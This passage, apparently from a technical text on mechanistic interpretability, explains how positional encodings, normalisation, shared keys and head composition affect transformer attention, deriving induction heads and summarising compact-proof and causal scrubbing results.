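where the denominator of softmax has dropped out because it is positive. Each remaining number contributes its own term to the sum, independently of the others. The worst case is therefore to fill all the free positions with whichever number contributes most. If the model is correct on every sequence with at most three different numbers, it is correct on every sequence. There are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ ways to choose those three numbers.

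Still shorter proofs avoid going through all the triples. They assume the worst about anything they don't compute, for example by treating all numbers well below the maximum alike, since those numbers receive little attention. These are average lower bounds on accuracy for some of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, with the approximate number of arithmetic operations:

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
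|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check sequences with at most three numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Avoid checking all triples | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Same, without separating averages from deviations | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |
| Low-rank approximation of the QK table | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ |
| Low-rank approximation of the QK table and direct path | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changes. In the fourth row, a small piece of understanding doubles the guarantee. When two terms share a variable, taking the worst case of each separately can assign that variable two different values. Moving the average part of one term into the other before taking the worst cases reduces this error. The guarantees also tended to be better for models whose QK table was closer to having a single singular piece, because the simplified account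 of the head is more accurate for those models.

Approximating the QK table as a whole worked reasonably well. When Gross and colleagues instead approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately, each error was small, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the table's error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up across a network's layers, which would make compact proofs hard to extend to larger models.

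## Position, normalisation and shared weights

The bilinear form $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ gives two vectors the same score however far apart they are in the sequence. It also leaves out that most models rescale each vector before a head reads it, and that in many models several heads share some of their weights. The framework can represent position and weight sharing exactly, though sometimes only by replacing one matrix with many. Normalisation is harder to represent because one part of it depends on the input and so cannot be folded into a fixed weight matrix.

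### Position as an added vector

GPT-2 adds a position vector $p_i$ to the token embedding at position $i$. The score then expands, as in O'Desky, into four terms:

$$(x_i + p_i)^T W_{QK}\,(x_j + p_j) = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j .$$

When position vectors are added to token embeddings, the attention score is a sum of four terms. The first compares the query token with the key token. The next two compare the query token with the key position and the query position with the key token. The last compares the two positions, regardless of the text. All four use the same QK matrix, so the framework handles added position vectors exactly. In a one-layer model, each term has its own table of scores. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the position-position table has about 4 million entries, far fewer than the token-token table.

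GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, so heads can copy position information through $W_{OV}$ as well as use it to compute attention scores, and later layers can use it to locate tokens. Elhage and colleagues added theirs just before multiplying by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which keeps the vectors out of the values and the residual stream.

Their position vectors were sinusoidal, consisting of pairs $(\sin m\omega, \cos m\omega)$ with a different frequency $\omega$ for each pair. Moving $n$ positions forward rotates each pair by the angle $n\omega$, so one fixed rotation turns $p_j$ into $p_{j+n}$ for every $j$. If $W_{QK}$ contains this rotation, each pair contributes

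$$p_i^T p_{j+n} = \cos\big((i-j-n)\,\omega\big) ,$$

which is largest for the key $n$ positions back. With $\omega = 1$ and $n = 1$, the contribution is 0.54 for the current position, 1 for the preceding one and 0.54 for the one before that. It rises again to 0.96 seven positions back, so a head needs several frequencies to single out one offset reliably.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts $\mu(i-j)$ from the score between query position $i$ and key position $j$, where $\mu$ is a fixed number for each head. The $\mu i$ term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving a bonus of $\mu j$ that favours later keys. ALiBi leaves the QK matrix unchanged.

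### One QK matrix for each offset

Rotary position encoding, which Llama 3 and Gemma use, changes the QK matrix itself. It divides the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs, each of which spans a plane, and rotates every plane by an angle proportional to the position. If $R$ is the rotation for one position, the head compares $R^i q_i$ with $R^j k_j$. The transpose of a rotation is its inverse, so

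$$(R^i q_i)^T (R^j k_j) = q_i^T R^{\,j-i} k_j = x_i^T \big(W_Q^T R^{\tau} W_K\big)\, x_j , \qquad \tau = j - i .$$

The absolute positions cancel, leaving only the offset $\tau$. A rotary head therefore has a family of QK matrices, one for each offset. Each is an ordinary bilinear form, so everything said earlier about such forms applies to it exactly.

For a small example, take a two-dimensional residual stream and a head with one plane that turns by 1 radian per position. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both multiply by 2, then

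$$W_{QK}^{(\tau)} = 4 \begin{pmatrix} \cos\tau & -\sin\tau \\ \sin\tau & \cos\tau \end{pmatrix} .$$

If the vector at both positions is $(1,0)^T$, the score is $4\cos\tau$. The table also lists the scores for a plane that turns 10,000 times more slowly.

| Positions back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 1 radian per position | 4.00 | 2.16 | −1.66 | −3.96 | 3.84 | 2.25 |
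| Score, 1/10,000 radian per position | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

In the fast plane, the same pair of vectors raises the attention score at one distance and lowers it at another, while in the slow plane distance hardly changes their contribution.

We don't need to store a separate matrix for every offset. A rotation by $\alpha$ equals $\cos\alpha\,\mathrm{Id} + \sin\alpha\,J$, where $J$ is a quarter turn. If $W_{Q,p}$ and $W_{K,p}$ are the two rows of the query and key matrices that belong to plane $p$, and $\theta_p$ is its speed, then

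$$W_{QK}^{(\tau)} = \sum_{p=1}^{d_{head}/2} \Big( \cos(\tau\theta_p)\, W_{Q,p}^T W_{K,p} + \sin(\tau\theta_p)\, W_{Q,p}^T J\, W_{K,p} \Big) .$$

A head with 128 dimensions thus needs 128 fixed matrices of rank at most 2, however long the text is.

The offset affects most of the tools from earlier sections. Each offset has its own QK table, and the singular directions of the QK matrix can change from one offset to the next. The offset also affects any method that splits $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into small pieces, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does, because in a rotary head the strength of a match between two pieces depends on $\tau$. The example matrix is fully symmetric at offset 0, but one position back its symmetric share is only $\cos^2 1 \approx 0.29$. O'Desky found that most heads favour the symmetric part, but for rotary models this finding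 refers to offset 0 and need not hold at other offsets.

### What trained models do with fast and slow planes

In the standard setting, the fastest plane turns by 1 radian per position and the slowest by about 1/10,000. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) examined how Gemma 7B uses this range. Each of its heads has 256 dimensions, which form 128 planes. A plane's contribution to a score is at most the length of the query's part in that plane times the length of the key's part. Barbero and colleagues averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations and the 16 heads of each layer. In every layer, the slow planes had much longer parts than the others. The model also used fast planes to some extent, mainly in the first and last layers. The value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate, had no such pattern.

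The heads that relied on the fastest planes attended by position alone. In the first layer, one attended to the current position and another to the preceding one. Heads of the second kind are part of the induction mechanism in the next section. Such a head results if all keys equal some vector $k$ and all queries equal $R^{-1}k$. The rotation then aligns the query with the key one position back, and fast planes rotate the other keys out of alignment within the fewest positions. Barbero and colleagues prove that this construction can bring the attention weight on that key arbitrarily close to 1 for texts up to a given length. This is impossible without position encoding, because if a text repeats one token, all the keys are identical and the head has to spread its attention evenly.

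Some heads use both fast and slow planes. The apostrophe head mentioned earlier uses fast planes to respond only when the preceding token is an apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues believe that a band of slow planes otherwise keeps the head's attention on its resting position.

Attention scores under rotary encoding need not fade with distance, although such fading is a common explanation of why the encoding works. The original argument that scores fade assumed that queries and keys were constant vectors. If they are independent random vectors from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. And for any query and any distance, there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance.

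Slow planes are well suited to matching content, but they still turn. Over 128,000 tokens, a plane at 1/10,000 radian per position completes about two full turns, so two vectors that match when close together can end up opposed. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this is why the slowest planes in Llama 3 turn more slowly, at about 1/500,000 radian per position. They also trained models with 2 billion parameters in which the slowest quarter of the planes didn't rotate. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on one dataset and from 6.443 to 6.442 on another. Stopping the fastest quarter instead gave 4.459 and 6.468. These differences are small, and the models' context of 8,000 tokens is too short to test the claim about long texts. Stopping the slowest planes would still make analysis easier, because planes that don't rotate contribute the same QK matrix at every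 offset.

### Fewer equivalent weights

Rotary encoding restricts the freedom to replace $W_Q$ by $S W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $S^{-T} W_K$. The new score is $q_i^T S^T R^{\tau} S^{-T} k_j$, which equals the old score at all offsets only if $S^T$ commutes with $R^{\tau}$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that if all planes turn at different speeds, $S$ can only rotate and rescale each plane separately. Each plane then has two free parameters, so a 64-dimensional head has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. *FPTQuant* (2025) uses the same transformations to prepare models for storage with fewer bits, and notes that reflections do not work because they do not commute with rotations.

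Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that, apart from special cases, these changes account for all the freedom in the query and key weights of a rotary layer. The heads can still be reordered, and the freedom in $W_V$ and $W_O$ remains. Adding sinusoidal vectors to the input, by contrast, removes no freedom. Tran and colleagues conclude that rotary attention represents a strictly larger class of functions, which might explain its popularity. Having fewer equivalent weight settings does mean more distinct functions for the same number of weights, but the rotary class doesn't contain the sinusoidal one. A head whose scores depend on content and ignore distance has no exact rotary counterpart, because rotary encoding rotates every plane.

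The remaining freedom is still enough to make some measurements arbitrary. Each plane has its own scale factor, so neither the length of a key nor the angle between two keys is a property of the function the model computes. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys with similar directions. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead it to discard different keys. They propose comparing keys by

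$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = (k_1-k_2)^T\, \Omega\, (k_1-k_2), \qquad \Omega = \mathbb{E}\big[q q^T\big] ,$$

which is the mean squared change in the score when one key replaces the other, and which no permitted $S$ can alter.

The same objection applies to the lengths that Barbero and colleagues measured. One can stretch the query's part in a plane and shrink the key's part to match, so only the product of the two lengths is well defined. In Gemma 7B, queries and keys both had their longest parts in the slow planes, so the finding probably still holds.

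### What normalisation leaves behind

Layer normalisation acts on each vector before a layer reads it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. A common variant, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the mean.

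Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the division by $\sigma$ into the neighbouring weights. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map, $P = \mathrm{Id} - \tfrac{1}{d_{model}} \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$, and multiplying by $\gamma$ is a diagonal matrix, so

$$W_Q\, \mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\big(W_Q\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, P\big)\, x + W_Q\,\beta .$$

The bracket becomes the new query matrix and $W_Q\beta$ becomes a bias. The keys and values work the same way. This step is exact, but $\sigma$ differs from one vector to the next. Leaving biases aside, the score is now

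$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j} .$$

The query's divisor $\sigma_i$ acts as a temperature, making the whole row of attention weights sharper or flatter, while each key's divisor $\sigma_j$ can change the ranking of the keys. Suppose the bilinear form gives 6 for key a and 4 for key b, with $\sigma = 3$ at a, $\sigma = 1$ at b and $\sigma_i = 1$ at the query. The scores are 2 and 4, so b ranks above a although a had the larger value before normalisation. If $\sigma_i$ doubles, the scores fall to 1 and 2. Key b still ranks first, but its weight drops from 0.88 to 0.73. If the queries have a bias, $\sigma_i$ also changes how much the match between the two vectors contributes to the score relative to the bias, because it scales only the match.

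In the first layer of a model that keeps position out of the residual stream, each token always has the same scale $\sigma$, so one can normalise the embedding matrix in advance. Elsewhere, analysts usually record $\sigma$ on one run and treat it as a constant, as they do with attention patterns. The sums are then exact on the recorded text. But Elhage and colleagues point out that the recorded scales reweight the paths, which makes it hard to compare paths through different sets of layers.

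Freezing $\sigma$ can also misrepresent the effect of removing a component. Suppose one head supplies half of every coordinate of the final residual stream. Freezing $\sigma$ attributes half of each logit to this head. But removing the head halves both the vector and its $\sigma$, so the logits don't change (apart from biases).

### Removing normalisation from trained models

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the nonlinearity from normalisation in all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average, which turns normalisation into a linear map plus a constant. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model beyond repair, so they changed one normalisation step at a time, starting with those before the MLPs, and trained the model a little between changes. An extra penalty kept $\sigma$ similar across positions.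 As a control, they trained other copies for the same amount with normalisation left in place.

| Model | Web text: original | Control | Without normalisation | Filtered Pile: original | Control | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
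| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The numbers are prediction losses. The models without normalisation beat the originals on web text, but only because they had trained on more of it. Their losses are 0.01 to 0.07 higher than the controls', and longer training didn't close this gap. The Pile is a broader collection of text, and the filtered version leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in the web text. On the unfiltered version, the XL model without normalisation had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a few sequences with very large losses account for the difference in averages.

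In these models the attention score is exactly a bilinear form plus bias terms in every layer, and crediting each head with its direct effect on the logits is also exact. Baroni and colleagues measured the improvement in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the credit the head receives when $\sigma$ is frozen. The average difference was 49% of the average effect in the original model, 58% in the control, and zero in the model without normalisation.

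Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another text. Many researchers had blamed normalisation for its errors, but removing normalisation did not improve the estimates on 480 prompts. The remaining nonlinear steps, softmax and the MLPs, must therefore cause most of the error. One plausible source is softmax's gradients, which vanish when attention is confident.

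Removing normalisation also kept the vector at the first position in GPT-2 Medium to a length between 300 and 500, when it normally grows to about 3,600. Yet the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%. An outlier at the first position is therefore not necessary for an attention sink, at least in a model that had already learned to use one.

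The models without normalisation were also overconfident. GPT-2 has a few neurons in its last MLP layer that affect all logits about equally and regulate confidence through the final normalisation scale $\sigma$. Removing the three most important ones made the original GPT-2 Medium worse but had no effect on the version without normalisation. The original model therefore uses the scale we would like to ignore, and findings from models without normalisation may not carry over to it.

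### Biases and normalised queries

An extra coordinate equal to 1 absorbs biases exactly, as shown earlier, and without rotary encoding the key bias cancels in softmax. With rotary encoding it no longer does, provided the model adds the biases before rotating. The score becomes

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T R^{\tau} (W_K x_j + b_K) ,$$

and the terms $x_i^T W_Q^T R^{\tau} b_K$ and $b_Q^T R^{\tau} b_K$ now depend on the key position through $\tau$. The second of these is a preference for certain offsets regardless of the text. If both biases are $(2,0)^T$ in the example head, it equals $4\cos\tau$, the same numbers as in the fast row of the table above. The framework can still absorb the biases, but it needs one enlarged matrix for each offset.

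Some models also normalise the queries and keys themselves. Ignoring learned scale factors, biases and rotation, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^T k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}\;\rho(q_i)\,\rho(k_j)} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the root mean square of a vector's coordinates. Dividing the residual stream by $\sigma$ shrinks $q_i$ and $\rho(q_i)$ equally, so $\sigma$ disappears from the scores. In its place each head has divisors of its own, which again act as a temperature on the query side and can change the ranking on the key side. These divisors depend on $W_Q^T W_Q$ and $W_K^T W_K$, so $W_{QK}$ alone no longer determines the attention pattern.

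This kind of normalisation also limits how selective a head can be. The largest possible score is $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, or 8 for a 64-dimensional head. If one key scores 8 and 1,000 others score 0, the first gets an attention weight of only 0.75. To concentrate its attention further, the head must give the other keys negative scores or learn larger scale factors.

### Shared and compressed keys and values

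While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier positions, and in long texts they take up a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. A layer with 32 heads in groups of four, for example, stores only 8 sets of keys and values. Each head keeps its own query and output matrices, so for head $h$ in group $g$

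$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^T\, W_K^g , \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h\, W_V^g .$$

The framework describes every such head exactly, but the heads in a group are no longer independent. They all depend on the same directions at the key position and read the same information from it, though they differ in their queries and in where they write. If two heads in a group read the same subspace, this is a result of the architecture, not something the model learned. Changing a stored key or value in an experiment affects the whole group, and any change of coordinates $S$ must be the same for all the group's queries.

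Sharing values has another consequence. If two heads of a group have the same attention pattern $A$, their outputs add up to

$$\big(A \otimes (W_O^1 + W_O^2)\, W_V\big)\, x ,$$

which is what a single head of ordinary rank could write. Two heads with separate value matrices could together move twice as many dimensions. Heads in a group therefore gain nothing on the output side from attending to the same positions.

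Compressed schemes store one short vector $c_j = W_C\, x_j$ per position and compute the keys and values of all heads from it. If $W_K^h = U_K^h W_C$ and $W_V^h = U_V^h W_C$, then

$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^T\, U_K^h\, W_C , \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h\, U_V^h\, W_C .$$

Now every head in the layer reads keys and values through the same matrix $W_C$. If $c_j$ has 512 dimensions, nothing outside a 512-dimensional subspace of the residual stream can move between positions in that layer. These formulas are also exact, but rotary encoding would put $R^{\tau}$ between $(W_Q^h)^T$ and $U_K^h$, which would prevent multiplying them in advance. One solution is to leave the compressed part unrotated and add a small rotary part to the score. The QK matrix is then the sum of a fixed matrix for content and a smaller matrix for position that varies with $\tau$.

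A sliding window leaves the QK and OV matrices unchanged but sets $A_{ij}$ to zero for all keys more than a fixed distance back. With fewer keys in the softmax, a head can concentrate on one key with a lower score than it would need without the window. Once the first token has left the window, the head needs another resting position. A rotary head with a window of 1,024 positions has only 1,024 QK matrices that matter. Information from further back can reach the query position only through intermediate positions in earlier layers or through layers without a window.

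## How heads in different layers combine

In a one-layer model, every head reads token embeddings, so it can only match one token with another. Heads in a second layer can also use the first layer's output, which has been added to the residual stream they read. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Without it, a second layer of attention would only add more skip-trigrams.

### Three ways to use an earlier head's output

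A head $h_1$ writes to the residual stream through $W_{OV}^{h_1}$. A later head $h_2$ multiplies whatever it reads by its query, key and value matrices, so it can use the output of $h_1$ in three ways:

| Kind | Where $h_2$ uses the output | What this changes | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | queries | what the query position matches | $(W_{QK}^{h_2})^T\, W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |
| K-composition | keys | what a key position is matched on | $W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |
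| V-composition | values | what $h_2$ moves | $W_{OV}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |

Products like these are virtual weights. They connect two layers directly, even if many others lie between them, because the residual stream only adds.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) study one example of each kind of composition in GPT-2 small. K-composition links heads that attend to the preceding token with induction heads, which we derive below. The other two examples come from a circuit that Wang and colleagues described for sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and inhibition heads receive this information through their values (V-composition). The inhibition heads then change the queries of mover heads (Q-composition), so that the mover heads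 attend less to "John" and copy "Mary".

### Virtual heads in the logits

Ignoring position and normalisation, a two-layer attention-only model is a product with one bracket for each layer:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} \otimes \mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id} \otimes \mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E) .$$

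Multiplying out gives

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h} A^{h} \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E\big) + \sum_{h_2}\sum_{h_1} \big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big) ,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads of both layers. With 12 heads per layer, there are one direct path, 24 terms for single heads and 144 terms for pairs.

Each pair acts like a head of its own, with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Its weights are

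$$(A^{h_2}A^{h_1})_{ij} = \sum_m A^{h_2}_{im} A^{h_1}_{mj} ,$$

a sum over all positions $m$ where the information could stop on its way from $j$ to $i$. If $h_2$ at position 9 puts 0.8 of its attention on position 8, and $h_1$ at position 8 puts 0.9 on position 7, this route adds 0.72 to the virtual head's weight on position 7. The weights are never negative and each row still sums to one.

Two heads that each attend one position back combine to form a virtual head that attends two positions back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one position back but none that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already serve this purpose. They also suggest that a model could find the subject of the previous clause by combining a head that attends to the previous clause with one that attends to the subject of a sentence.

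The number of pairs grows quadratically with depth, which could give a model many small virtual heads for tasks that need little information, such as tracking the tense of a text. But virtual heads have no weights of their own. The 144 pairs above share the weights of 24 heads, so training can't adjust one pair without affecting others.

### How composition changes attention scores

The expansion of the logits treats $A^{h_2}$ as given, which hides Q- and K-composition. To see them, we have to expand the scores of a second-layer head. At position $i$ the head reads

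$$x_i = W_E t_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{m} A^{h}_{im}\, W_{OV}^{h} W_E\, t_m ,$$

where $h$ runs over the first-layer heads. Substituting this for both vectors in $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ gives four kinds of terms:

| Composition | Term |
|---|---|
| None | $\mathrm{Id} \otimes \mathrm{Id} \otimes \big(W_E^T W_{QK} W_E\big)$ |
| Q | $A^{h} \otimes \mathrm{Id} \otimes \big(W_E^T (W_{OV}^{h})^T W_{QK} W_E\big)$ |
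| K | $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{h} \otimes \big(W_E^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^{h} W_E\big)$ |
| Q and K | $A^{h} \otimes A^{h'} \otimes \big(W_E^T (W_{OV}^{h})^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^{h'} W_E\big)$ |

Every term has the form $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$ and contributes this amount to the score:

$$\sum_m \sum_n (A_q)_{im}\,(A_k)_{jn}\; t_m^T\, W\, t_n .$$

$A_q$ specifies which positions $m$ supplied the token information now at the query position $i$, and $A_k$ does the same for the key position $j$. If either matrix is the identity, the corresponding position uses its own token. $W$ is a vocabulary-by-vocabulary table that assigns a number to each pair of tokens. With 12 heads in the first layer, $A_q$ and $A_k$ each have 13 possibilities (the 12 heads plus the identity), which gives 169 terms.

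In V-composition, the second head moves information that the first head has already moved, so we can treat the pair as a single virtual head. We can't do this for Q- and K-composition, because their terms go through the second head's softmax before they affect the output.

### Deriving the induction head

Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the preceding token, so its pattern $A_{prev}$ has a 1 in row $j$ and column $j-1$. K-composition with this head gives the term $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A_{prev} \otimes W$. Only $m = i$ and $n = j-1$ remain in the double sum, so the term contributes

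$$t_i^T\, W\, t_{j-1} .$$

If $W$ has large positive entries on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, the score is high when the token before the key position matches the current token. The second-layer head then attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If its OV table copies the token it attends to, the head predicts that this token will follow again and is called an induction head.

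Take the text A B C A with a start token in front. Let a match have a score of 8, the start token a fixed score of 4 and everything else a score of 0. At the last position, where the query is A, the head computes the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | A | B | C | A |
| Token copied from the previous position | – | start | A | B | C |
| Score | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
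| Attention weight | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When the current token is the later A, the second-layer head attends to position 3, because the first-layer head has copied A there. It reads B from that position and raises the logit of B. The earlier A, at position 2, gets almost no attention because the token before it was the start token. One position before the later A, the query is C, which hasn't occurred before, so the second-layer head puts 0.95 of its attention on the start token and writes little if that token's value is small.

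The head needs only a rule for matching a token with itself and another for copying. The weights don't have to link A with B, so the head works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. Bietti and colleagues wrote the same K-composition term as an associative memory, as described earlier.

Induction heads can also match more than one token. In some two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found a first-layer head that attends slightly further back than the preceding token. They suggest that it helps create a term $A_{-1} \otimes A_{-2} \otimes W$, where $A_{-1}$ attends one position back and $A_{-2}$ attends two back. This term compares the token one position before the query with the token two positions before the key. Together with the basic term, it favours places where the last two tokens both match.

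If the residual stream contains position vectors, a model can also use Q-composition. One head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and a later head uses that position in its query to attend to the token that followed. Rotary models don't add position vectors to the residual stream, so they can't use this method directly.

An induction head's attention pattern isn't enough to explain how the head works. The pattern shows which token the head will copy, but not that this depends on the token before the copied one. Gradients can also fail to show this dependence, because they become small when the head puts nearly all its attention on one token.

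### Evidence from a two-layer model

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues measured how large each matrix product is compared with its factors. If $M$ is the later head's matrix in the product and $N = W_{OV}^{h_1}$, the composition score is

$$C(M, N) = \frac{\|MN\|_F}{\|M\|_F\, \|N\|_F} .$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, or equivalently of the sum of its squared singular values. The score lies between 0 and 1. Even random matrices overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices with the same shapes. For random directions in 768 dimensions, this baseline is about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$.

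In the diagram published in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the only substantial composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and some second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mostly to the preceding token, and the second-layer heads were induction heads. Most other heads seemed to work alone.

They later found that a bug in their software had affected this diagram. For K-composition, the code should have computed the norm of $W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V$, with the first two factors from the later head and the last two from the earlier one. To save time, it moved a factor from one end to the other and computed, for example, the norm of $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T$. As we saw with $W_O W_V$ and $W_V W_O$, this reordering keeps the nonzero eigenvalues the same but can change the singular values, and therefore the Frobenius norm.

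The wrong formula happened to measure something close to induction. Its value is high when the earlier head moves the same information into the keys that the later head's queries use, and it filters out other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the model has more composition than it first seemed.

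A high composition score shows that one head reads what another writes, but not that it uses the information for matching. Elhage and colleagues tested this by examining the eigenvalues of two tables for each induction head. The table $W_E^T W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E$ should match tokens with themselves, and the OV table should copy them. Both had strongly positive eigenvalues in all the induction heads. Selecting heads for high K-composition doesn't guarantee this result, because the score uses the Frobenius norm, which ignores signs. Positive eigenvalues still indicate only average behaviour, as we saw with copying.

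"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also tests the model on a sequence of random vocabulary tokens repeated three times. In the repeats, the induction heads attended to earlier copies of the tokens that would come next. This is strong evidence that the heads use repetition in the text, since a head that had only learned common phrases should fail where ordinary word statistics don't help.

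#### Isolating virtual heads

V-composition appeared unimportant in the two-layer model, but many small virtual heads could still matter together. No single activation contains only their contribution, so one can't simply set it to zero. Elhage and colleagues instead ran the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it with these patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream instead. The resulting loss reflects only the direct path.
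3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save the new outputs, but add those saved in step 2. The loss now includes the direct path and the terms for single heads.
4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run. Each repetition includes paths through one more head.

In step 2, every head reads only the embedding because earlier heads add nothing to the residual stream, so the saved outputs contain no V-composition. The fixed patterns still include the effects of Q- and K-composition, so the procedure removes only virtual heads. In a two-layer model, step 4 includes every path, and the drop in loss from step 3 measures what the virtual heads add.

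This drop was small. Most of the benefit from attention came from single heads in the second layer, which include the induction heads. The result applies to one small model, and Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger ones. The link from duplicate-token heads to the values of inhibition heads in GPT-2 small is some evidence for this.

Other papers have used the same distinctions. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks K-composition scores during the training of a two-layer model. It compares the links between heads that later become previous-token heads and heads that later become induction heads with other links. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) separately ablates the Q, K and V pathways to find which ones a two-layer model needs for sentences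 like the one about John and Mary.

### How complete is the simple account of induction?

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces a stricter way to test explanations of a model's behaviour. Researchers take the activations that an explanation implies are irrelevant to the behaviour, replace them with activations from other texts, and check whether the behaviour persists.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The test used tokens after which induction helps more than bigram statistics, and the model's loss on them was 0.160. Running its two induction heads on an unrelated text raised the loss to 0.213. The scores below give the percentage of this increase that each explanation recovers, and they can be negative or exceed 100%.

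In the simple account, the queries and values of the induction heads come from token embeddings, and the keys come from the previous-token head. Later versions add more detail:

| Hypothesis | Q alone | K alone | V alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include all first-layer heads, with patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also use the last three positions for Q and K | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
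| Use the real outputs of the previous-token and self-attending heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treat self-attending heads as always attending to their own position, for Q | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also allow exceptions in the previous-token head, for K | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account is least accurate for queries. Several first-layer heads attend mostly to their own position, so the vector there is no longer just the token's embedding, and the induction heads rely on this changed vector. Where the induction heads attend also depends partly on the last two or three tokens.

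The self-attending heads initially made the test look worse than it should have because their patterns vary a lot between texts. These heads attend to all copies of the current token. But in the first layer, identical tokens have identical values, so attending to any copy gives the same output. Treating these heads as if they attended only to their own position therefore preserved most of the loss.

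The hypothesis with the highest score, 91%, leaves several heads unexplained by letting them run normally. The last hypothesis is more specific and still recovers 89%. Its exceptions include some two-token quotation marks, where the previous-token head sometimes attends further back.

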